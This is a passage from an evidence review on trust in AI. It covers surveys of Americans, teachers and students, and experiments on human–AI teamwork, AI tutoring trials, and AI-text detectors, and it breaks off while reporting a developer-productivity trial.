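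In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 79% of Americans said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75% said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without oversight. The timing may have raised these figures. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) explains that the pollsters questioned 1,976 adults while the Pentagon was threatening the AI company Anthropic in a public dispute. The question about lethal force also didn't specify how much time or information the human should have, so even a decision made in ten seconds would fit its wording.

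Americans are more pessimistic about AI in education than in health care. In the March poll by Quinnipiac University, 64% thought AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in April 2025, and 27% thought it would do more good. For health care the split was 45% to 43%. Wrong answers can do more damage in health care, so perhaps respondents were also thinking of lost learning.

Similarly, a second Quinnipiac poll in April, described in *Americans back AI education in college but remain wary of its use* (2026), found that 74% of Americans considered it important for colleges to teach students how to use AI, but 52% opposed AI tutors and 59% opposed using AI to screen applications.

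Doubts about AI in education may also concern its benevolence more than its ability. In an August 2023 survey, 1,506 Americans rated AI higher on ability than on benevolence, and the gap was widest in education. They had more confidence in AI for drafting essays and answering students' questions than for planning lessons or supporting individual students. Respondents who knew more about AI thought it more capable in education but not more benevolent.

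### Teachers and students

Teachers know the work that educational AI is used for better than most poll respondents do. In 2023, Viberg and colleagues surveyed school teachers in Brazil, Israel, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the United States. According to a summary by Biały and colleagues, teachers who understood AI better and felt more able to use it saw more benefits in educational AI, had fewer concerns and trusted it more. Age, gender and level of education made no significant difference, although they often do in surveys of the public.

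Teachers trusted AI more where their cultural values included stronger collectivism and a stronger dislike of uncertainty. The second result is slightly odd, because Biały and colleagues also cite research in which people from countries where people tend to dislike uncertainty were more likely to demand strict regulation of AI. Both findings could hold if such people want firm rules and also like tools that give definite answers, but the surveys did not test this.

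Understanding AI may lead teachers to trust it, or teachers who already like it may learn more about it. Nazaretsky and colleagues offer some evidence that understanding leads to trust. They found that American science teachers were more willing to trust and adopt educational AI after clear explanations of how it makes decisions and how it could complement their work. Greater trust is an improvement only if the teachers had trusted it too little before. A better test would be whether they then accept more of the tool's good recommendations and fewer of its bad ones.

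A favourable opinion of AI does not always lead to use. In Sadykova and Kayumova's 2024 study of Russian teachers, 91% saw AI as an interesting and useful tool, but most reported having little skill with it and using it infrequently. Zhang and colleagues found that trust made trainee teachers in China more willing to accept educational AI, but that its usefulness and ease of use mattered more. Worries about privacy and safety reduced trust among trainees from rural areas but not among those from cities.

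Students are more cautious about AI when they would bear the consequences of a decision. Lünich, Keller and Marcinkowski asked German students in 2024 about software that predicts academic performance. The students were generally more willing than other Germans to have AI in their lives, but this difference disappeared for uses that carry considerable risk to the individual. They also saw more risk in performance prediction than the general population did, perhaps because they understood it better or had more to lose.

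Using an AI tool can change what students worry about. Tossell and colleagues had American engineering undergraduates write an essay with ChatGPT and asked for their views. The students did not find writing easier with it. Afterwards they saw it less as a way to cheat and more as a tool to work with, but they still doubted its accuracy and would accept its help with grading only if an instructor supervised. Because they were judging a writing assistant, their answers are poor evidence of how they would treat software that checks a structure.

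Experience with AI usually goes with more favourable attitudes towards it, but Biały and colleagues mention research by Horowitz and colleagues in which familiarity with the task that AI automates may reduce support. That would make sense for engineers. An engineer who has redone many calculations by hand knows where they tend to go wrong, and so might trust an AI tool that checks beams less than a client would, even if both had used AI equally often.

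### Using AI without trusting it

More Americans are using AI chatbots, but more also say they distrust AI. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, while the share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* similarly finds that more Americans call themselves knowledgeable about AI than two years earlier, but fewer trust businesses to use it responsibly.

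Many Americans use AI even though they distrust it. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about, and 76% said they could trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever. Those shares add up to 127%, so at least 27% of Americans belong to both groups.

People who say they distrust AI but still use it are not necessarily inconsistent, because they may use it only where a mistake would do little harm or is easy to catch. It is worrying when they act on its answers without checking them. A poll cannot distinguish people who do this from those who check everything, because it records whether people have used AI but not what they did with the output.

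Americans who said they knew more about AI were more likely to trust its information, but also more likely to be very concerned about AI. Among those who said they knew a great deal, 25% trusted its information most or almost all of the time and 50% were very concerned, compared with 12% and 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. A survey that asked only about trust or only about concern would have given a misleading picture of the more knowledgeable group.

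People can also fear a system and still want to use it. In an Irish study by Cugurullo and Acheampong, many respondents feared AI-driven cars but were willing to adopt them as soon as possible, because they expected benefits for themselves, their cities and the environment.

### What the answers can and cannot establish

The American polls used questions that sound alike but are not interchangeable. The table sets out their results for education and the military.

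| Poll | Subject of the question | Education | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens Institute of Technology, February 2024 | Trust in the institution to use AI responsibly | 52% trust higher education | 55% trust the military |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Trust in the institution to use technology responsibly | 66% trust schools | 58% trust the military |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Harm or good from AI in education; AI selecting military targets | 64% more harm, 27% more good | 36% support, 51% oppose |
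| Laughlin, May 2026 | Trust minus distrust in the institution to use AI responsibly | −3 for schools and universities | Not on the list |
| Laughlin, May 2026 | Positive minus negative expectations of AI's impact over five years | +5 | Not on the list |

Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in education by a margin of 37 points. Less than two months later, Morning Consult's respondents expected a positive effect by a margin of 5. Opinion probably did not change that much between March and May. Quinnipiac asked by telephone whether AI would do more harm than good, whereas Morning Consult asked whether its impact over five years would be positive or negative. Answers also varied by subject within Morning Consult's survey, where respondents expected AI to be bad for children and young people by a margin of 14 points despite expecting it to be good for education.

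The choice of question can reverse a comparison between groups. In the Quinnipiac poll, 26% of Generation Z, born from 1997 to 2008, trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers. But when Morning Consult asked about AI companies and products by name, trust minus distrust was 4 among Generation Z and 9 among boomers. Younger Americans therefore seem to trust information from AI more than older Americans do, but trust the companies that make it less. On average, 58% of all respondents had no opinion of the named brands, and many of these attitudes may therefore not be firmly held.

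Researchers often use the word "trust" loosely. In the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, it appears more than 100 times on average, although only about a tenth of the studies focus on trust. The word can refer to a machine's reliability, a company's honesty or a person's willingness to buy. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux examined 83 experiments and other empirical papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions and found that many defined it incompletely or not at all. Two surveys on trust can therefore have different results because they measured different things.

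Quinnipiac asked respondents to suppose that an AI tool was proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted to rely on both, 14% on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone. It is hard to tell whether these answers reflect a sensible preference or a bias. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the wish for a human second opinion as a sign of distrust. But two readers who make different mistakes can catch some of each other's errors, so the 81% may have chosen the most accurate option. The 14%'s choice is more likely to reflect algorithm aversion, unless they valued something besides accuracy, such as having a person to question or hold responsible.

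People may also misunderstand the system they are judging. Stai and colleagues surveyed 264 visitors to an American state fair, and 88% wrongly believed that surgical robots already operated autonomously in standard practice. If such a group reported low trust in "robotic surgery", a hospital would learn little about its actual machine, which a surgeon controls.

The same difficulty applies to the 57% who would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. The question did not specify a car or a road, so respondents may have imagined a car with a better safety record than their own driving, in which case their discomfort was undertrust, or one that could not handle their roads, in which case it was well calibrated. To learn whether people trust such cars too little, researchers would have to offer them rides in a particular car with a known crash rate and record who accepted.

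## Experiments that compare settings directly

Survey respondents may picture a different system in each setting. To find out whether the setting itself affects trust, researchers would have to test the same system in different settings and tell people how well it performs. Few have tried, and most of the experiments that come close change something else along with the setting.

Kneer and Loi (2025), in *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, compared trust in an AI with trust in a human expert of the same ability. About half of the 1,276 participants trusted the two equally, but the result varied considerably across the five areas of use. Kneer and Loi call equal trust "calibrated", but it is only part of calibration, because someone who overtrusts the AI and the expert to the same degree would also pass their test.

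Their participants also held human agents more responsible for harm than AI agents, but blamed supervisors of AI agents more than supervisors of human agents. If a commander replaces an analyst with software, the public may therefore place on the commander some of the blame the analyst would have received.

### The same workflow in advising and medicine

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the same workflow in different settings. They already had data from 157 people who had judged a human academic adviser working with or without an AI. For a medical version, they asked 166 people online to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. They analysed the two sets of answers together.

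The patients watched a video of a technician doing the scan, which paused twice for a check. In the version without AI, the technician compared his scan with pictures in a reference book. In the other versions, he either asked an AI to check it, or the AI monitored the scan throughout and gave feedback without being asked. In half of the videos, he made a mistake at both points, such as losing the vein, and then corrected it. The AI was always right, and every scan was satisfactory in the end.

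Mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the human expert. Averaged over the two settings, trustworthiness fell from 79 to 68 out of 100, and perceived expertise fell from 5.8 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Trust in the AI hardly changed when the human erred, and trust in the pair as a team showed no reliable change. People apparently rate a person lower for an error even if the AI catches it before it does any harm.

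Kim and colleagues found no reliable difference between advising and medicine in how much mistakes lowered trustworthiness. However, most versions of the experiment had fewer than 30 participants, so it could easily have missed one. The published averages imply that mistakes lowered the adviser's trustworthiness by about 15 points and the technician's by about 7. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the true effects were equal. If the gap is real, people penalized mistakes more in advising, where less was at stake.

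The way the AI entered the work changed perceived expertise only in medicine. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 7.

| How the expert's work was checked | Academic adviser | Ultrasound technician |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.87 | 4.61 |
| By an AI, when the expert asked | 5.67 | 4.99 |
| By an AI, automatically | 5.73 | 5.71 |

The adviser's three ratings differ by no more than chance would produce. The technician's rating was 1.1 points higher with automatic checks than with no AI, although he was the same man doing the same scan. The checks might be a good reason to trust the procedure more, since they could catch errors that the technician doesn't suspect, but they are not evidence that he is better at scanning.

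After a scan without mistakes, people were also more willing to use the technician again if the AI had monitored him automatically (6.2 out of 7, compared with 4.6 without AI and 4.7 when he asked it for help). This result depends on the choice of statistical method. Ratings were divided among the 27 people who saw him ask the AI, with 14 giving a 6 or 7 and seven giving a 1 or 2. In their comments, some participants took asking as a sign of inexperience and others as a sign of care.

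Earlier findings were mixed. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues found that patients thought less of physicians who used computerised diagnostic support, while a 2015 study by Brooks and colleagues found that asking for advice can make a person seem more competent. Kim and colleagues interpret their own result as a bonus for automatic checks rather than a penalty for asking, because the technician who asked the AI was rated no worse than the one without AI. But the technician without AI also stopped to consult a book. No video showed him working with neither visible help-seeking nor monitoring, so a penalty for seeking help would explain the ratings equally well.

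Another weakness of the comparison between settings is that the format and the sample changed along with the setting. The advising participants used an interactive program, the medical participants watched a shorter video, and Kim and colleagues did not randomly assign people to settings. They do not claim that the higher stakes in medicine caused the difference.

On this evidence, people probably think less of an expert who makes a mistake whatever the setting, but how much credit they give an expert for automatic checks depends on the setting. A client who sees software correct an engineer's beam calculation would probably think less of the engineer, even though the correction makes the building safer. Engineers would then have a reason to hide such corrections.

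### What people look for in different fields

The idea that people's reactions to algorithms depend on the task is older than these experiments. Kim and colleagues trace it to *Task-dependent algorithm aversion* (2019) by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann. In *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, Irlenbusch (2026) concludes that neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general preference for them explains the results. People may underuse good systems because they cannot see how the systems work, and over-rely on poor ones, sometimes to pass on responsibility.

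Responsibility also matters to the people a decision affects. Ploug, Jørgensen and Holm (2026), in *Drivers of trust in AI across the domains of finance, law, and healthcare*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. The study had three samples of about 300 Danish adults, and each sample considered one decision: whether to grant a home loan, whether a defendant was guilty of assault, or whether a patient had skin cancer. In each of six rounds, participants picked the AI system they would trust most from three that varied in six features.

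The most important feature in the loan and assault cases was that a professional took responsibility for the final decision, while in the skin cancer case it was precision. In all three fields, people penalised a system for lacking a feature more than they rewarded it for having one.

The researchers used focus groups to choose decisions of roughly equal importance, so differences in stakes probably do not explain this result. A likelier explanation is that a laboratory can test whether a mole is cancerous, whereas a verdict also has to be fair and somebody has to answer for it. But the experiment tested only one decision in each field, so it cannot separate the effect of the field from the effect of the particular task. Lawyers might care mostly about precision in a tool that searches for precedents, for example, and patients might want a responsible doctor to decide who gets a scarce kidney.

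Another recent experiment, *Trust in AI: supportive vs. autonomous roles across four domains* (Grankvist, Larsson and Lindström Kupiainen, 2026), compared AI that supports a decision with AI that makes it, in healthcare, finance, education and the workplace. According to Kim and colleagues, some preferences recurred across all four settings, but people's views of each role depended on the context.

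In *The Impact of Human Implication for AI-Supported Decisions Over Perception of Trust*, Zinopoulos, Fahmi and colleagues (2025) varied the field and the type of support separately by writing 20 short stories about people using a chatbot, one for each combination of five fields and four types of support. In one story, the owner of a new pastry business uses AI to design a logo. Some participants read a version in which she chooses from several designs and asks a graphic designer for advice. Others read a version in which she immediately uses the only design the AI produces.

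Participants trusted the AI least in the health stories, at 2.6 to 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.1 to 3.7 in the other fields. They trusted it most for creative work, but the type of support made less difference than the field. Giving the user a larger part in the decision made participants feel the user had more control, but did not raise trust overall.

This is weak evidence that the field itself matters, because the effect of "health" rests on four particular stories, which may have described more serious consequences than a bad logo. The reported statistics also imply that only about 51 of the 103 participants were included in the comparison between fields.

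### Deciding, creating and who is better at the task

Experiments on performance give stronger evidence that the task matters. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. On the measures the researchers chose, it would usually have been better to use only the stronger of the two.

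The loss came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, where it averaged 0.27. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than the stronger partner by 0.19. That gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between deciding and creating is statistically reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that people can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

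The result also depended on whether people or the AI did the task better. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI did, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across two tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, so following it every time would have made them less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. A reliance rate that is right for classifying birds would therefore be wrong for spotting fake reviews.

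Part of the apparent difference between sectors may come from differences in the tasks. AI in schools often creates content, such as lesson plans and comments, while AI that identifies targets chooses between categories. A study of teachers might find that AI helps and a study of targeting officers that it doesn't, purely because of the task. Tasks also vary within each sector. Teachers and engineers make decisions, such as marking an essay or approving a beam, and officers also write plans.

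*Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence from a survey of 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable the uses were, which leaves little for the sector to explain separately. The sector could still affect acceptability through these qualities, for example if people see a tool as riskier because an army uses it. The findings also concern acceptability, which is not the same as trust.

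The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are all more than three years old. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more decisions, and adding a person to those decisions will tend to lower accuracy unless people get better at knowing when to overrule the AI. A court or a bank might still want a person to take responsibility, as Ploug and colleagues' participants did.

People may be able to learn when to overrule an AI if they find out which answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback, and only 10 of the papers had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When the AI explained its answers, the human–AI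 combination did better than the stronger partner by 0.30 if people also got feedback, and worse by 0.31 if they didn't.

The gain of 0.30 is uncertain, and none of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other differences between them could explain it. If feedback does have this effect, it would create another difference between sectors that has little to do with attitudes. A driver sees within seconds whether the car has braked for an obstacle. An engineer may never learn that a beam is weaker than the software calculated, because the building may never carry its full load, and a targeting officer may not find out who was in a lorry that was hit.

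### The missing comparison

Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) came closest to an experiment that covers military and civilian settings together, using a conjoint design for armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. People were often more willing to support these technologies than to trust them, especially in areas such as police surveillance. Dolan (2023) reports in *The "trust paradox" of AI* that belief in the technology's effectiveness and a fear of missing out may be among the reasons. But an armed drone and a surgical system are different machines, so a difference in trust between them could come from the machine or from the setting. The experiment also left out education and engineering.

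No experiment appears to compare trust in the same AI system across education, engineering and the military. Researchers could base one on Cabrera and colleagues' method. They could ask people to find faults in images with the help of an AI that is right 73% of the time for every group, and tell some people that the images show students' diagrams, others that they show welds, and others that they show military vehicles. If they also varied the penalty for a mistake independently of the description, they could see whether the word "military" changes how often people follow the AI or whether only the penalty does. Volunteers would still lack a soldier's training and an engineer's legal duties, so the experiment would need to include soldiers and engineers.

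## Experiments in education

Researchers measure k, the learning that a student loses by accepting a finished answer, by letting students work with an AI tool and then testing them without it. A teacher who approves a tool's messages or marks needs to know instead how often it errs and how many of its errors she will catch. A school also needs to know what happens to pupils the tool misjudges.

### Performance with the tool and without it

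The best-known trial is reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school revised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook, some had a chat interface to GPT-4 much like ChatGPT, and some had a guarded tutor built on the same model. The guarded tutor had the correct solutions, a list of common student mistakes supplied by the teachers, and instructions to give hints but not the answer.

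Practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot than with the textbook alone, and 127% higher with the guarded tutor. On the exam, which students took without AI, those who had practised with the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only the textbook. Students who had practised with the guarded tutor scored about the same as the textbook-only group.

The chatbot's mistakes might have caused the loss. In the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues report that the open chatbot was right only 51% of the time when asked each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Students often followed it anyway, which is an example of automation bias. The published estimates imply that the chatbot raised practice scores by 36 percentage points on problems it always got right, but on problems where its reasoning was always wrong, students scored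 about 9 points lower than they would have with a textbook.

Faulty reasoning in the practice answers made little difference to exam scores. Bastani and colleagues therefore think scores fell mainly because students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and did not work through the problems. Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the estimated exam loss of 3.5 points on problems the chatbot always got right could be due to chance.

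Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came closer to isolating k by giving GPT-5 the correct solution to every problem in advance. In their second experiment, 585 American adults worked on fractions, some with the AI in a sidebar that later disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had lost the AI solved 71%, and people who had never had it solved 77%. Participants were paid the same whatever they answered, so some may have done worse because they lost patience, not because their skills had declined.

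Most of those with AI (61%) said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less willing to make an effort.

An open chatbot can also help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Some of the immediate gain probably came from cheating on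 the test, because the gain falls by almost half when students who admitted breaking the rules are excluded.

The way students used the chatbot probably explains much of the difference from the Turkish trial. At Middlebury, 61% of the students who used AI worked with it throughout, mostly by asking for explanations. Another 9%, perhaps seven people, had it do the work for them. Their essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but when they wrote alone a week later, the advantage was gone.

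The seven people who chose to delegate provide only weak evidence. Contractor and Reyes also collected six experiments in which researchers randomly selected some users of an AI tool and steered them towards hints, explanations or taking their own notes. The steering raised later test scores in four of the six experiments.

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI tutor with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic from the tutor and another in a class with experienced instructors and group exercises. In the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), the median test score was 4.5 after the tutor and 3.5 after the class. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about an hour in class. According to the public broadcaster KQED, the tutor's instructions were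 to write no more than a few sentences, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try for themselves first. Because students could also go at their own pace with the tutor, the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from those instructions.

Newer trials cover more students and longer periods. In England, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutor with ordinary revision for GCSE science exams, which pupils take at about 16. The pupils with the tutor scored 2.56 marks higher, but 31% of the pupils who took the first test did not take the second, and more dropped out of the group without AI. If those who left that group were its stronger pupils, the result overstates the tutor's benefit.

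*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which instructors built whatever AI tools they thought would suit their classes. The trial involved 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The instructors made practice tutors, coaches that answered with questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer. Li and colleagues randomly chose which classes would start using the tools immediately and which would wait a term, then compared scores on exams taken without AI, mostly on paper, with scores from earlier years.

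The table puts these results in standard deviations. A positive number means that the students with AI did better.

| Trial | Learners | What they used | Compared with | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Turkish high-school students | Open chatbot | Notes and textbook | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Turkish high-school students | Guarded tutor | Notes and textbook | −0.01 |
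| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | American adults online | Chatbot with the solutions | No AI | −0.20 |
| Contractor and Reyes | American undergraduates | Open chatbot | Web search and library | +0.28, then +0.21 after a week |
| *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* | English GCSE pupils | AI tutor | Ordinary revision | +0.33 |
| Li and colleagues | University students | Instructors' own tools | The same courses without them | +0.26 by class, +0.32 by student |

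Both losses occurred where students learn by doing the exercise and the AI would do it for them if asked. Asking about gene editing is more like reading a good textbook, and a student can learn a lot from the reply.

Li and colleagues credit the gain in their trial to the instructors' freedom to design their own tools. But they had no group with a standard chatbot, so they cannot separate the effect of that freedom from the effect of any sensible tutor, or of an instructor's enthusiasm for something they had built. Their estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval by class that runs from 0.02 (almost no benefit) to 0.51 (a very large one).

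Most of these tests came soon after the lesson. In the Turkish trial the exam followed within minutes, so *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) treats the trial's result as a measure of very short-term performance rather than lasting knowledge. The loss might fade, or it might grow as students skip more practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which uses millions of records from a commercial mathematics platform, found that students spent less time on problems and learned less in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. This is a correlation, and four of the researchers work for the platform's owner, but it would be hard to explain if the loss faded by itself.

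### Whether students can tell

Students in the Turkish trial who had used the open chatbot did not notice that it had harmed their learning, so they would not have known to stop using it. Those who had used the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, when they had done about the same.

Contractor and Reyes asked students to guess how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score in the second session. The measured effect was a gain of 3.9 percentage points. Students who had worked without AI guessed 25.5 points, while those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0. Trying the tool and then taking a test without it may have corrected the expectations of the group allowed to use AI, and a teacher could arrange both in a lesson or two.

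Students can also benefit without noticing. In Li and colleagues' trial, exam scores rose but course evaluations did not. In a separate survey, students who said the AI had improved the course outnumbered those who said it had made it worse by sixteen to one, but fewer than half of those invited replied. Student satisfaction is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to trust an AI tutor or drop it.

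Haritz and colleagues want schools to teach calibrated trust directly. In one of their lessons, pupils sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree and then program it to see where such a system goes wrong. The researchers have not tested whether the lesson changes how pupils use a chatbot. Such knowledge may not be enough, because in one of the experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected, written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the AI but did not raise their exam scores.

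### What a better model would change

Bastani and colleagues found that practice scores suffered when students copied wrong answers from a chatbot that got half of a school's mathematics problems wrong. That error rate reflects the models of 2023, and this harm should shrink as models improve. The loss of learning may persist, since it appeared in Liu and colleagues' experiment even though the AI had every solution.

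*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled trials and found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used ChatGPT-4. It suggests that most teaching tasks did not need the newer model's abilities. A better model may even increase the learning loss for some students. In Contractor and Reyes's theoretical model, students compare the essay they could write with the one AI would write for them, and delegate once the AI's essay is good enough. As AI essays improve, more students have a reason to delegate, though those who want explanations get better ones.

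AI tutors could become easier to set up as AI improves. Bastani and colleagues had to supply their guarded tutor with solutions. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors worked from two general prompts and wrote their own lesson plans, exercises and answer keys for the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools. Students learned as much from them as from human tutors. Schools still cannot assume the same result for younger pupils, who may have less reason to work than graduate school applicants.

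### When a tutor approves each message

A teacher can reduce the risk of bad advice by reading the AI's messages before students see them. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi tried this with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Pupils who got a question wrong on Eedi's mathematics platform received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which Google's LearnLM model drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

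The tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. They later reviewed the drafts they had altered and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. This review would not have found errors in the drafts they had approved unchanged. Even if the tutors missed as many errors as they caught, the error rate would be under 0.3%. This is good evidence about the model's reliability on these questions, for which it had the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, but little evidence about its reliability when answering whatever a pupil types.

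Most of the tutors' changes were unrelated to mathematics. About 44% altered the pace, often because the AI kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on, and about 20% altered the tone. A teacher might reasonably trust such a tool to teach fractions but not to notice that a pupil is fed up.

Pupils learned at least as much with the supervised AI as with a human tutor alone. After working with the supervised AI, they solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. The advantage over the human tutor is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points.

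An approval rate measures reliance, and a high one can mean that the drafts are good or that the tutors have stopped reading them closely. Here the drafts were evidently good, but 82% of the tutors said that the AI's most useful feature was letting them support several pupils at once. If a school uses it to give each tutor more pupils, the tutors will have less time to read each message. Researchers could plant errors in the drafts to measure how many the tutors would then miss.

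The same test would work for AI-suggested marks. Teachers would mark some essays with no suggestion, some with a sound one and some with one deliberately set two grades too low. If marks drop in the last group, the teachers are following the AI. Counting how often teachers and the AI agree would not reveal this, because a teacher who sees the suggestion first may agree with it only because they saw it.

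Some teachers probably trust AI too little. Knowledge at Wharton, published by Hamsa Bastani's business school, reports that teachers tended to dismiss the advantages of AI while students were too optimistic about their learning. Bastani attributes both to a lack of training. Explanations like those Nazaretsky and colleagues gave science teachers might help.

### When the pupil bears the error

A school could reasonably buy an AI tutor with safeguards on the basis of these trials, but could not use them to justify automated marking or cheating detection. A wrong mark or accusation can seriously harm a pupil, while a tutor's occasional bad hint does little harm.

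Contractor and Reyes had three or four people and a language model grade every essay, and combined the scores. This works well for comparing two groups of a hundred students because random errors largely cancel. If a marker is typically one point out on a ten-point scale, the average of a hundred marks will be only about a tenth of a point out. But each student's mark will still typically be a point out, so a good average is not enough to show that individual grades are accurate. If the marker is consistently harsh on one kind of writer, the errors do not cancel even in the average.

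Detectors of AI-written text raise the same problem more sharply. Contractor and Reyes ran Pangram 4, a recent commercial detector, on their students' essays. Two supervisors per room watched the group forbidden to use AI, and Pangram classified 6.6% of that group's text as AI-generated. Some of those students may have used AI secretly, and others may write in a style that resembles it, so 6.6% is an upper limit on the detector's error rather than a measurement of it. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2025 comparison of four detectors by Jabarian and Imas, in which Pangram's false positive rate was close to zero.

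Even a low false-positive rate matters when few pupils cheat. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and catches 90% of those written by AI. If 20 essays in 1,000 are AI-written, it flags 18 of them and about 10 honest ones, so more than a third of the flagged essays are honest. If the errors are random, a pupil who hands in 40 honest essays over several years has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag. But the errors may not be random. If the detector reacts to a pupil's natural style, the false flags will fall repeatedly on a few pupils and never on most.

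A correct flag may mean that a student broke a rule on AI use, if the school has one, but it doesn't mean that the student avoided learning. At Middlebury, students who combined explanations from AI with some AI drafting had 57% of their essay text flagged. They also had the highest scores on the test that followed, well above those of students without AI.

A flag can therefore be a reason to talk to a pupil, but it is a poor reason to punish one. To contest it, the pupil needs other evidence, such as earlier drafts, the document's editing history or a conversation in which they explain the essay. Contractor and Reyes's software saved the students' writing screens at intervals to catch large blocks of text that appeared suddenly. The same record would clear a student who had typed the essay a sentence at a time, if the school kept it and let the student use it. An AI-suggested mark is easier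 to contest because a second teacher can read the essay without seeing the suggestion.

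## Experiments in engineering and software work

Engineers can often test an AI's output before anyone depends on it. A programmer can run the code, and a structural engineer can compare a calculation with one whose answer she knows. For some faults, this probably makes their trust better calibrated than a student's or a targeting officer's. But a test gives evidence only about what it measures, and experiments have found that programmers and design engineers greatly misjudge what it doesn't measure.

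### How much time AI saves programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025.

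Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to shorten them by 24%, and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%.

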